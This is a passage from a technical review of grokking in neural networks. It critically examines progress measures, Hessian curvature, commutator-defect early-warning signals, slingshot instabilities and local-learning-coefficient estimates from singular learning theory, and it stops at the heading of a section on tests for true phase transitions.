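Nanda and colleagues infer from their measures that grokking is not a sudden shift. Mallinar and colleagues found similar gradual curves, yet argue that such transitions are not generally "a mirage", because neither accuracy nor test loss shows any early sign of them. Both conclusions can be true, since the first is about how the mechanism forms and the second is about how well the model performs. Neither implies that the jump must be an artefact whenever some internal measure changes gradually.

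Some measure always changes gradually before a jump. The number of training steps, for example, rises steadily but does not explain the jump. A progress measure is also a scalar metric like accuracy, and a researcher can rescale any quantity that only increases so that it increases at a constant rate. An average over all examples may even be smooth because it blends abrupt changes in individual ones. Restricted loss and the circulant measure are persuasive because experiments, such as deleting frequencies or supplying the pattern in advance, tie them to performance.

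Another difficulty is that researchers derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, as Barez and colleagues observe. Mallinar and colleagues say the same of their own measures, which they call "a posteriori". At step 5,000 of the addition run, nobody could have computed restricted loss without first identifying the five key frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five from the 56 distinct frequencies.

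Comparing a network with its own final state is especially risky because even a random walk becomes steadily more similar to its own endpoint. When a point starts at zero and wanders at random in a space with very many dimensions, its cosine similarity to its endpoint is about √s after a share s of the walk. The similarity therefore reaches 0.5 a quarter of the way through and keeps rising smoothly. Mallinar and colleagues' second measure, the cosine similarity between the current feature matrix and the final one, also improved gradually, but it has this problem. The circulant measure avoids it by comparing the matrix with a general pattern.

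However, the key frequencies were growing before accuracy moved, even if researchers recognized their importance only in hindsight. A researcher could strengthen the case by checking whether frequencies that the final network doesn't use also grew for a while. Researchers can compute some measures without a finished network, including the weight changes that Barak and colleagues tracked and the curvature measures proposed as early warnings.

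Even if a progress measure had none of these faults, the jump could still be real. In the example of the ball in the left-hand valley, if training slowly raises the tilt b from 0 to 2, the tilt is an excellent progress measure because it rises steadily, causes the jump and predicts when it will happen. The ball still jumps from −1 to 2 when its valley disappears. In the same way, a circuit might grow gradually until the memorising state becomes unstable and the network quickly switches to using the circuit.

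The evidence from the addition network is mixed on whether this happens. Excluded loss rises over thousands of steps and then levels off around the start of clean-up. On the training sums, the network seems to shift gradually from memory to the circuit, largely before test accuracy jumps, which counts against a sudden switch. But the weights fall sharply during clean-up, and this last stage could speed up through either ordinary decay or a loss of stability. For the rolling ball, we can predict the change from the critical tilt of 2, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general criterion for predicting when the network's change will come.

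## What curvature measurements show around the jump

Researchers can measure curvature at any step from the current weights and some training data, whereas restricted loss requires knowing the finished circuit. If the loss landscape changed shape recognisably before test accuracy rose, researchers could predict the rise during training. They might also learn whether the memorising state becomes unstable at that point.

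### The Hessian and its eigenvalues

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The *Hessian* is the table of these rates for every pair of weights:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

For a network with 290,000 weights, the Hessian has about 84 billion entries, so researchers usually compute only its most extreme eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the Hessian's principal directions. To find the largest, called the *sharpness*, a program nudges the weights along some direction, records how the gradient changes, uses that change as the next direction, and repeats until the direction stops changing.

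A loss of stability would affect the smallest eigenvalue instead. In the rolling-ball example with a = 3, the curvature where the ball rests is 3x² − 3. It falls from 6 at b = 0 to about 4.0 at b = 1 and 1.2 at b = 1.9, and reaches zero at b = 2, where the valley disappears. A valley that is about to vanish therefore gets flatter in one direction, but the sharpness may not change at all, so rising sharpness is no evidence that stability is about to be lost. Under plain gradient descent with weight decay of strength λ, a network's resting state becomes unstable when the smallest eigenvalue drops below −λ.

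The Hessian also can't distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ from one in which it stays constant, because the second derivative at w = 0 is zero in both.

### Changing the curvature without changing the function

Sharpness depends partly on how a network stores a function. In the two-layer linear mode of Saxe and colleagues with s = 1, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², and the sharpness is the larger of the two. It is 2 if a = b = 1, but about 100 if a = 10 and b = 0.1, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

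The same rescaling is possible in a ReLU network, by multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10. It also works for the query and key matrices of a transformer, which affect the attention pattern only through their product. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) credits Dinh and colleagues (2017) with showing that, for this reason, the usual measures of sharpness can't determine how well a network generalises.

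This matters for grokking because weight decay makes such trades by itself. It pulls the pair (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), because that shrinks the sum of squares while keeping the product at 1. The sharpness falls fifty-fold, although the network's answers stay almost the same. A researcher who saw such a fall during the plateau might mistake it for a sign that the network was reorganising its solution.

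### The commutator defect

Xu used a measure that doesn't require the Hessian. From the current weights, take one gradient step on a random batch A of training examples and then one on another batch, B. Call the result θ_AB. Then go back and take the two steps in the opposite order to reach θ_BA. The *commutator defect* is

D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|)

where η is the step size, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. If the landscape has no curvature, the first step doesn't affect the second gradient, so the order makes no difference and D is zero. For small steps,

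θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the loss on the two batches.

Zero curvature gives a defect of zero, but a high defect doesn't have to come from high curvature. Suppose there is a single weight w, and the two batches have the losses h(w − a)²/2 and h(w − b)²/2. These are bowls with the same curvature h and slightly different lowest points. Working through the two steps gives exactly

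D = |a − b| / (|w − a| · |w − b|)

The curvature h cancels out of D. With a = 0 and b = 0.1, D rises 110-fold, from about 0.001 at w = 10 to 0.11 at w = 1, as w moves down a bowl of constant curvature.

D rises here because the gradients shrink as the weight approaches the bottom, while the disagreement between the batches stays the same. In a real network the Hessian changes too, and it may shrink along with the gradients as the fit improves, so the example doesn't prove that measured rises in D have this cause. To find out, a researcher would need to plot the numerator of D and the gradient sizes separately. Like sharpness, the defect also depends on the scale of the weights, since it uses gradients and Hessians in the same coordinates.

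### Growth before the jump in modular arithmetic

Xu extended the addition experiment to six operations modulo 97, training networks on each from three random starts, with and without weight decay. With weight decay, the networks grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², but never a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Without weight decay, one of the 12 matched runs on the four easier operations grokked, at step 41,700.

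During training, Xu regularly took the median of nine measurements of D. Xu defined the *onset* as the first step at which D exceeded both 20 and ten times its early level (the median of the first three readings). In all 12 grokking runs with weight decay, onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average of 1,117. D peaked at 500 to 2,000 times its early level in these runs, and was 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs that didn't grok.

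A sign test on these 12 runs gives p = 0.0002, but this only rejects the hypothesis that onset was equally likely to come before or after the jump. Any event that always happens early in training would pass the same test. For example, training accuracy always reaches 100% before a network groks, but that isn't a useful warning of the jump.

D grew even on the two operations that the networks never grokked, reaching between 30 and 50 times its early level, well past the tenfold threshold. Xu acknowledges that the early curves of successful and unsuccessful runs overlap, and that the gap between them is "only apparent retrospectively". Without weight decay, D also accelerated comparably on the four easier operations, though grokking almost never followed.

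Xu calls growth in D necessary for grokking, though not sufficient. But in a wider sweep, the same four operations grokked at all six learning rates. That makes 72 runs if every random start succeeded, and only 43 had a detectable onset and entered the analysis of lead times. D peaked at only about 20 to 60 at the highest learning rates, compared with 10,000 at the lowest. Networks can evidently grok without D passing the threshold, and no particular level of D triggers the jump.

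### One-dimensional paths and orthogonal curvature

Xu interprets these results as showing that the network travels along a nearly one-dimensional path while curvature builds up in the other directions, until the network escapes from the memorising region and generalises. As evidence for the path, Xu recorded the changes in each attention matrix every 100 steps and applied *principal component analysis*, which ranks directions by how much a set of points varies along them. The first component accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance in runs that grokked.

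That sounds like strong confinement, but a path with no preferred direction scores almost as high. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long random walk through a space with very many dimensions, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²)

The first component holds about 61% and the second about 15%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

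They also derived the walk's position along each component. Along the first, its position is proportional to cos(πt/n), where t is the current step and n is the total number of steps. This curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. A plot of only the first component can therefore make a random walk look like a smooth switch between two states, even though no switch occurred.

Xu compared the networks with random walks of matching step lengths and found the first component 5 to 20 standard deviations above that baseline. This shows that the weights moved persistently in some direction, but not that something confined them. If a random walk has a constant drift, its first component lies along the drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the spread of variance in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, resembled that of a random walk with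 a large drift.

Weight decay could cause much of the drift in Xu's runs. Acting alone, it would shrink all the weights in proportion, so they would move along a straight line and one component would hold 100% of the variance. At Xu's settings, it would shrink the starting weights by about 94% by step 2,900, roughly when the addition networks grokked. A high share of variance in the first component may therefore mostly reflect the shrinking of the random starting weights.

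Xu also split the difference θ_AB − θ_BA into a part inside the subspace of leading components and a part perpendicular to it. The ratio of the perpendicular part's length to the length of the whole difference was 1.000 in all 36 combinations of operation, weight decay and random start. But almost any vector would give this result, because a 24-dimensional subspace of a 290,000-dimensional space contains only about √(24/290,000), or 0.9%, of a random vector's length. The perpendicular part then has a relative length of 0.99996.

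Xu recognises this problem and compares the share captured by the path's subspace with the share captured by random subspaces. The path's subspace captured 1.8 to 2.9 times more, so the difference vector is somewhat less orthogonal to the path than chance would make it. This is evidence against the curvature being orthogonal to the path, although Xu takes it as confirmation.

Even if the network's path were exactly orthogonal to the directions of high curvature, that wouldn't be evidence of an escape. It would mean that the loss rises steeply on either side of the path, like the walls of a canyon, which don't block movement along it. To block the network, a barrier would have to lie across its path, and these measurements don't show whether one existed.

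### What the interventions changed

To test for causes, Xu trained a network normally and found 16 leading directions of its path. Xu then retrained it, and after step 500 multiplied the part of the gradient outside those directions by 1 − s. At s = 0.75, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later than usual. At s = 1, none of 12 runs grokked.

The complete failure at s = 1 is not surprising, since the network could then follow the gradient in only 16 of its 290,000 dimensions. Random subspaces of the same size also prevented grokking at full strength. The result shows that movement along the learned directions isn't enough for grokking. Xu sometimes describes it as showing that this movement is necessary, but the intervention left the movement intact and so didn't test that.

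At intermediate strengths, random subspaces delayed grokking by less than 50 steps. Xu treats this as evidence that the learned directions are special, but AdamW's rescaling offers a simpler explanation. A random subspace contains almost none of the gradient, so the intervention multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 1 − s, which AdamW largely cancels. Intervening on the learned subspace also changes the gradient's direction, which AdamW doesn't undo. A better control would change the gradient's direction by the same amount using other vectors.

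In the opposite experiment, Xu pushed the weights along the direction of θ_AB − θ_BA every 50 steps. The pushes were 50 to 500 times the size of a gradient step, and other runs received equally large pushes in random directions. All 27 runs grokked at about step 3,200, as they would have without pushes. The defect therefore looks more like a by-product of training than a cause of grokking, at least in modular arithmetic.

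### Bracket strings and commands

A follow-up paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), applied the same onset rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network gives the current nesting depth at each point in a string of brackets. The SCAN network had about 1.5 million weights and 2,048 training examples, and the Dyck network had about 150,000 weights and only 50 training examples.

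On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, 11 of them after an onset and one without any onset. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, all after an onset. This is better evidence than the first paper's because Xu had fixed the thresholds before trying the new tasks.

The onset was nevertheless a poor guide to when the jump would come. The runs below differ only in their random starts:

| Task and learning rate | Onset step | Grokking step |
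|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

Two SCAN runs had onsets at the same step, but one took four times as long to grok as the other. On Dyck, the network with the earliest onset was the last to grok.

The lead also depends on the definition of grokking. For three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, it was 2,700 to 7,300 steps when grokking meant accuracy staying above 98% for three checks in a row, but 400 to 1,200 steps when it meant reaching 95% once. Onset was at step 200 in all three runs. Readings in this analysis were 100 steps apart, so onset fell within the first three readings, which were also used to set the baseline.

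The interventions gave different results from those in modular arithmetic. On Dyck, a single push along the commutator direction brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking, while repeated noise at right angles to the gradient brought grokking forward to about step 8,500. That is about 11% sooner than the fastest ordinary run, which grokked at about step 9,500, though Xu reports a speed-up of about 32%. In the main SCAN experiment, three ordinary runs at the same learning rate grokked even sooner, between steps 6,500 and 7,200.

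Suppressing the gradient outside the learned directions delayed grokking on both tasks. A softer version, which penalised that part of the gradient, prevented grokking on SCAN within the allotted steps. But the Dyck networks grokked under both kinds of suppression, so this part of the gradient is not necessary for grokking in every case.

Xu's account of the mechanism also changed between tasks. In modular arithmetic, the two largest singular values of an attention matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along its main directions, became nearly equal before the jump. One then became much larger than the other, and test accuracy rose soon afterwards. On Dyck and SCAN, this separation happened only after the networks had grokked, so it can't have caused the jump there. Xu attributes it to continued weight decay.

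### A lead time that outgrows the run

Xu fitted the lead time to a power of the grokking time across learning rates. The exponent was 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. All three are above 1, so Xu concludes that the warning comes proportionally earlier when training is slower.

Such a law can't hold for long, because the lead can't exceed the time from the start of training to the jump. For SCAN, the fitted formula is

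lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

For any run that takes longer than about 39,000 steps to grok, the SCAN formula puts the onset before training began. The slowest SCAN run took 115,000 steps, and the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, while the actual lead was 112,000. The Dyck formula fails in the same way for runs longer than about 51,000 steps.

An exponent above 1 requires no special mechanism. If onset always came at step 1,000, a network that groks at step t would have a lead of t − 1,000 steps. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the lead against t would be t/(t − 1,000). This is 2 at t = 2,000 and 1.01 at t = 100,000, so a straight line fitted over this range would have a slope above 1. The exponents show only that onset is delayed less than grokking when training slows down.

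In modular arithmetic, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00003 raised the average grokking time from about 2,700 steps to about 136,000, a factor of 50. Onset moved from roughly step 1,600 to step 8,000, a factor of only five. Xu presents the result at the lower rate as a 95% warning window. One could equally say that the signal came early in training and was little help in predicting when, in the next 128,000 steps, the network would grok.

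The longest reported leads are also uncertain. For the runs that took about 570,000 steps, Xu gives an average lead of 558,000 steps, which would be 98% of the run, but lists the normalised lead as 0.55. Xu's example run had a lead of about 400,000 steps.

### Instability from finite steps

Curvature can also cause abrupt changes by making training steps overshoot. In the bowl calculation for plain gradient descent, the overshoot grew with each step when the sharpness exceeded 2/η. Cohen and colleagues (2021) called this limit the edge of stability and argued that gradient descent on neural networks typically operates there. Under AdamW, the limit depends on the rescaled curvature, so 2/η is not the right threshold for the raw sharpness.

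Notsawo and colleagues studied a related instability in a transformer with about 400,000 weights trained on addition modulo 97. They build on Thilak and colleagues (2022), who described *slingshots*, in which training with adaptive optimisers alternates between stable and unstable periods. Thilak and colleagues found that grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of slingshots.

For most of training, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue stayed close to zero and the largest was high. During slingshots, the smallest became negative, and the weights changed direction abruptly from one step to the next. Of all the curvature evidence, this comes closest to showing a sudden change in the weights themselves.

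Slingshots can't explain every late jump, though. Lyu and colleagues proved that networks can grok under continuous equations, in which no step can overshoot, and Mallinar and colleagues observed grokking in kernel machines trained without gradient descent. Notsawo and colleagues also saw slingshots continue after the network had generalised. A negative eigenvalue during a slingshot may only mean that a step overshot and moved the weights to a part of the loss landscape with a different shape.

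An unstable run can look like a single clean jump if accuracy is tracked only until it first crosses a threshold. In one Dyck run in the follow-up by Xu, at a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but didn't stay there for three checks in a row until step 11,900. The three runs at this learning rate each crossed 98% between 80 and 87 times.

### Forecasts from the first 400 steps

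Notsawo and colleagues tried to predict grokking from oscillations in the training loss near the start. Under the continuous version of gradient descent, the loss obeys

dL/dt = −|g|² and d²L/dt² = 2gᵀHg

where g is the gradient. The first equation means that the loss can't rise, and the second that its rate of change depends on the curvature along the gradient. Because Notsawo and colleagues used the whole training set at each step, random batches can't explain their oscillations. A loss that repeatedly rises and falls must therefore come from the optimiser, either because its steps overshoot or because it carries momentum from earlier steps.

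They trained networks on half the addition table with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they filtered the slow trend out of the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy (sum of squares) of the remaining oscillations. A heat map of this energy resembled one of test accuracy at step 10,000, so they suggest stopping runs that lack the early oscillations.

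The resemblance between the two maps is weak evidence that oscillations predict final accuracy, because learning rate and weight decay affect both. The oscillations may add nothing to what an experimenter already knows from those settings. Notsawo and colleagues don't say how many runs a fixed cutoff would have classified correctly, and they acknowledge that high learning rates can increase oscillations without producing grokking. For simplicity, they count every network that generalises as having grokked, even without a delay, so their method concerns whether a network generalises by step 10,000, not when or how abruptly.

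### Advance warning and hindsight

Xu's onset rule is the more promising of the two because it uses only information available during training and its thresholds were fixed before the SCAN and Dyck experiments. It still lacks a proper count of false positives, which are runs where D passes the threshold but the network never groks. In modular arithmetic, this happened on both of the operations the networks never grokked. Xu reports no false positives for the follow-up, but bases this on the fact that none of six control runs without weight decay grokked, not on whether D passed the threshold in those runs.

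None of these studies shows that curvature can predict in advance both whether and when a network will grok. A convincing test would fix the prediction rule first, apply it to new runs, including many that never grok, and record each forecast before the outcome. It would also compare the forecasts with simple alternatives, such as the average delay in earlier runs with the same settings. Both papers on the defect are single-author preprints, so the test would be more convincing if another group ran it.

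The rise in D is fast but doesn't require a discontinuity. If D grows a thousandfold at a steady rate over 1,100 steps, it increases by only about 0.6% per step. To distinguish such growth from a real break, a researcher would need to measure D much more often around the onset and then repeat the run with smaller steps. It would be even better to measure the smallest eigenvalue, because that would show a memorising state losing its stability. This work need not take much computing time, since Xu estimates that reproducing all the modular arithmetic experiments takes about nine hours on one Apple computer.

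## Degeneracy of the loss landscape as a measure of change

At x = 0, the Hessian is zero for both the loss x⁴ and a constant loss, but their low-loss regions differ in size. The loss x⁴ exceeds 0.0001 once the weight x is more than 0.1 from zero, while the constant loss stays the same however far the weight moves.

A minimum is *degenerate* if the weights can move away from it in some direction with no change in the loss, or with a smaller change than in a quadratic bowl. If a network that stops memorising and starts calculating also moves to a more degenerate part of the landscape, measuring degeneracy could reveal the change without using test accuracy.

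### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Consider all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. For the loss x², they fill an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), and for x⁴ an interval of width 2ε^(1/4). If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks 100-fold and the second only 10-fold. With more weights, the width becomes a volume V, and for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

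apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. (The same letter often stands for weight decay, which is unrelated.) It is 1/2 for x² and 1/4 for x⁴, and a lower value means a more degenerate minimum. Here are some values for two weights, x and y:

| Loss | Second derivatives at the minimum | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | Positive in both directions | 1 |
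| x², with y unused | Positive in one direction | 1/2 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | All zero | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | All zero | 1/4 |

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this number from an older one that describes a whole model. They interpret it as a measure of complexity because specifying the low-loss region takes about λ more bits each time the allowed error halves.

Curvature affects the constant c but not λ, so x² and 100x² both have a coefficient of 1/2. For the same reason, the rescaling that distorts sharpness does not change λ, which is 1/2 wherever ab = 1 in the two-layer linear mode. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters λ.

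### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights w* and let them wander. At each step, a program moves the weights a little way down the gradient of the training loss, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. In the long run, it visits weights w with a probability proportional to

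exp(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2)

where n is the number of training examples, γ is the strength of the pull, and β, which sets the weight given to the loss, is normally 1/ln n. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

If the pull is negligible, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for x² and 1/(4nβ) for x⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which there is an exact formula, and the estimates were accurate. For most other networks there is no exact value to compare with.

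The estimate depends on the sampling settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the weights don't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large make the walk unstable and the estimate too high. If the pull is weak, the weights may drift into a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

With a strong pull, the weights stay so close to w* that they hardly respond to the landscape. In a direction with curvature h, the estimate is then

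½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

instead of ½. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which estimates the coefficient in a network trained on addition modulo 53, uses nβ = 2 and γ = 5. At those settings, the loss x² would give an estimate of 0.22. Where the curvature is much smaller than γ/(nβ), the estimate is nearly proportional to it, so the method partly measures the curvature it was meant to improve on.

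This probably explains an odd result in Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to 500 data points, with x restricted to one of three ranges. When a polynomial has fewer coefficients than there are data points, λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower, and lowest for the narrowest range. The likely reason is that high powers of small numbers are tiny (0.5²⁰ is about one millionth), so changing their coefficients barely affects the loss, and the sampler can't distinguish those directions from flat ones. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials coincide on a restricted range, but two different polynomials can't agree throughout an interval.

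An estimate therefore describes the landscape at a certain resolution. Comparing estimates from different steps of one run, with the settings fixed, is safer than trusting any single value.

### A switch in the posterior as data grow

The coefficient comes from *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where different weights can give the same function. A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights a probability rather than choosing one network. This probability, called the *posterior*, is proportional to the prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss on n examples.

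The probability of a region of weights depends on how well its best network fits the data and on how many nearby networks fit almost as well. Networks whose loss is more than about 1/n above the region's minimum contribute little. The rest fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, so the region's total probability is roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the region's *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

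The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A but a coefficient 10 higher. Their free energies are equal when

n/ln n = 10/0.01 = 1,000

which gives n ≈ 9,100. With less data, the learner prefers the simpler region A, and with more data it prefers the better fit of region B. The switch is fairly sharp. At 8,860 examples A is ten times as probable as B, and at 9,380 examples B is ten times as probable as A. The shaken ball in the rolling-ball example switches valleys through the same kind of competition.

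But it is a switch in a Bayesian posterior as the amount of data, n, grows, and n stays fixed while a network groks. The formula doesn't include training time, so it can't predict at which step anything will happen.

The formula also gives no critical n for the simplest version of grokking. The memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the difference in loss is close to zero. The solution with the lower coefficient therefore has the higher posterior probability at every n, unless the constant terms that the formula omits outweigh the difference in coefficients. If that is the generalising solution, it has the higher posterior probability throughout the run, and the plateau is only the time training takes to reach it.

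### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the posterior with ordinary training in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network receives six inputs, only one of which is active at a time. It compresses them into two numbers, then uses those numbers to approximate the original inputs. Its weights assign each input an arrow in a plane. At many of the points where the gradient is zero, the arrow tips form a regular polygon, such as a hexagon that represents all six inputs or a pentagon that represents only five.

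The pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and the hexagon has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The simple formula predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at n ≈ 445. When Chen and colleagues included constant terms estimated from the prior, the prediction rose to 601. They then sampled the posterior at different values of n and found that the hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700. The theory works well here for the posterior, although the constant terms, which it treats as minor, raised the prediction by about a third.

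In ordinary training, by contrast, Chen and colleagues never observed a change from pentagon to hexagon, even though they trained the networks on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to prefer the hexagon. They suggest that a barrier may separate the two states, or that the change is possible but very unlikely at any given step. They conclude that transitions in the posterior ("Bayesian" transitions) and transitions during training ("dynamical" transitions) are not necessarily related.

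During training, the loss stayed on a plateau while the network was near one polygon, then dropped as it moved to another. The estimated coefficient rose at each drop. Chen and colleagues propose that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two states at some n. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw. Two cases were inconclusive because the predicted n was so small that the formula may not hold.

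Grokking fits this proposal poorly. In the toy model, the network moves to a lower loss but a higher coefficient. A network that groks would have to move to a lower coefficient with almost no change in training loss, and such a move usually has no critical n.

### Stages in two small transformers

In larger networks, the coefficient does sometimes fall. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of two transformers, one with about 3 million weights that learned to predict text and one with about 50,000 weights that learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They divided training into stages at the plateaus in the coefficient curve, then looked for changes in the networks during each stage.

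| Network | Steps | Changes during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Text | 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases and uses word position |
| Text | 6,500–8,500 | Starts to form heads that attend to the previous token |
| Text | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| Linear rule | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Linear rule | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
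| Linear rule | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |

Each network also had a final stage in which they found no significant change.

Hoogland and colleagues say the coefficient can reveal developments that the loss doesn't show. The clearest candidate is the linear-rule network between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Its performance on typical inputs kept improving, so the ordinary test loss didn't reveal that it was getting worse on large inputs. Meanwhile, the estimated coefficient fell substantially. Many of the weights that rescale values near the output went to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. Statistics based on the Hessian didn't show clear stage boundaries in this network.

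The text network's coefficient also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories don't account for such falls. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, for example, only become more complex as they learn one mode after another.

These stages aren't evidence of a discontinuity. The last stage in the table lasted 194,000 steps. To find the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve and looked for points where its slope against the logarithm of training time fell below a threshold. A boundary is therefore a pause between two periods of change, and a different threshold could give a different number of stages. The researchers expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

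### The coefficient during grokking

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured the coefficient while networks learned addition modulo 53. Each network had 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs, and the results are averages over 100 random starts. After the networks fitted the training data, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak. It then fell as test accuracy rose sharply, although the estimate used only training data.

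The sum of the curvatures (the trace of the Hessian) followed nearly the same path as the coefficient until the networks had grokked. Some of that agreement may come from the sampling, since a strong pull makes the estimated coefficient proportional to this sum. After grokking, the coefficient kept falling to a plateau while the total curvature began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think the networks became simpler overall but sharper in the directions they still used. This seems plausible because a sharper direction can add any amount to the total curvature but at most ½ to the coefficient.

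These measurements fit the idea that networks move from a complex memorising region to a simpler generalising one, but the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived don't establish that order. With modulus p and K hidden units, they put the memorising coefficient between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,800 to 27,100 in the experiment. The formula for a typical generalising solution is K(3p − 1)/2, or about 80,900. The generalising coefficient would be lower only if the trained network effectively used fewer than about 340 of its 1,024 units, or fewer than about 35 if the lower memorising value is correct. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may fall below their reference value. Their memorising formula also holds the first layer fixed, so the two numbers don't describe quite the same model.

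Lakkapragada asked whether the change in free energy could predict how long grokking takes. Grokking occurred in 168 of 500 networks trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 53. The hypothesis was that the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in free energy, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions. The slope had the expected sign, but the fit was weak. A second test, on the toy model that Chen and colleagues studied, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

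The weak fit isn't surprising. In the Arrhenius law, the speed of a transition between two states depends on the height of the barrier between them, not on the difference between the states. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but the barrier is too high for it to turn into graphite on any human timescale. Lakkapragada lists a way to estimate such barriers as future work.

### Objections to the degeneracy account

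The coefficient was mostly matched to known events after the fact. Hoogland and colleagues first divided training into stages and then looked for something that changed in each one. With enough candidate measurements, such a search would probably succeed for most stages even if the boundaries meant little. In its favour, the coefficient can be computed without knowing the finished mechanism, unlike the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues, and similar stages appeared in repeated runs. But despite the word "drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work.

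A more basic objection is that gradient descent doesn't sample the posterior. Cullen and colleagues cite work that treats gradient descent with random batches as approximate Bayesian sampling, because the batches act as noise, but they admit that a complete theoretical connection is missing. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their runs had no batch noise and still grokked. Lau and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that noise matters in other tasks. When they trained an image-recognition network, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower coefficients and better test accuracy. One would expect this if noisy training prefers degenerate regions, but it doesn't show that training visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

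Nor does a low coefficient have to mean that the network has found a simple rule. Lau and colleagues give a counterexample in reply to a critic, Skalse. Their model has one weight w and computes

w⁸ · (simple function) + (1 − w⁸) · (random lookup table)

The coefficient is 1/2 when the simple function is correct but only 1/16 when the lookup table is correct, because the model then hardly changes as w moves away from zero. A Bayesian learner with this model would be biased towards the lookup table. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks are different. For modular addition, researchers have to measure whether the general rule is the more degenerate solution rather than assume it.

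Finally, the coefficient is also a scalar metric that sums contributions from the whole network, so it may not change if one part becomes simpler while another becomes more complex. Hoogland and colleagues point to later work that measures it separately for different parts of a network.

The exact coefficient, like accuracy, can turn smooth change into a jump. The loss x⁴ + ax² changes smoothly with a, but its coefficient is 1/2 for every positive a and drops to 1/4 at a = 0. A sampled estimate would instead fall gradually, over a range of a that depends on nβ. A sharp fall in a measured coefficient therefore needs the same check as a sharp rise in accuracy. The researcher should change the resolution, here by varying nβ and γ, and see whether the location and shape of the fall stay the same.

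## Tests for a true phase transition: system size, barriers and hysteresis

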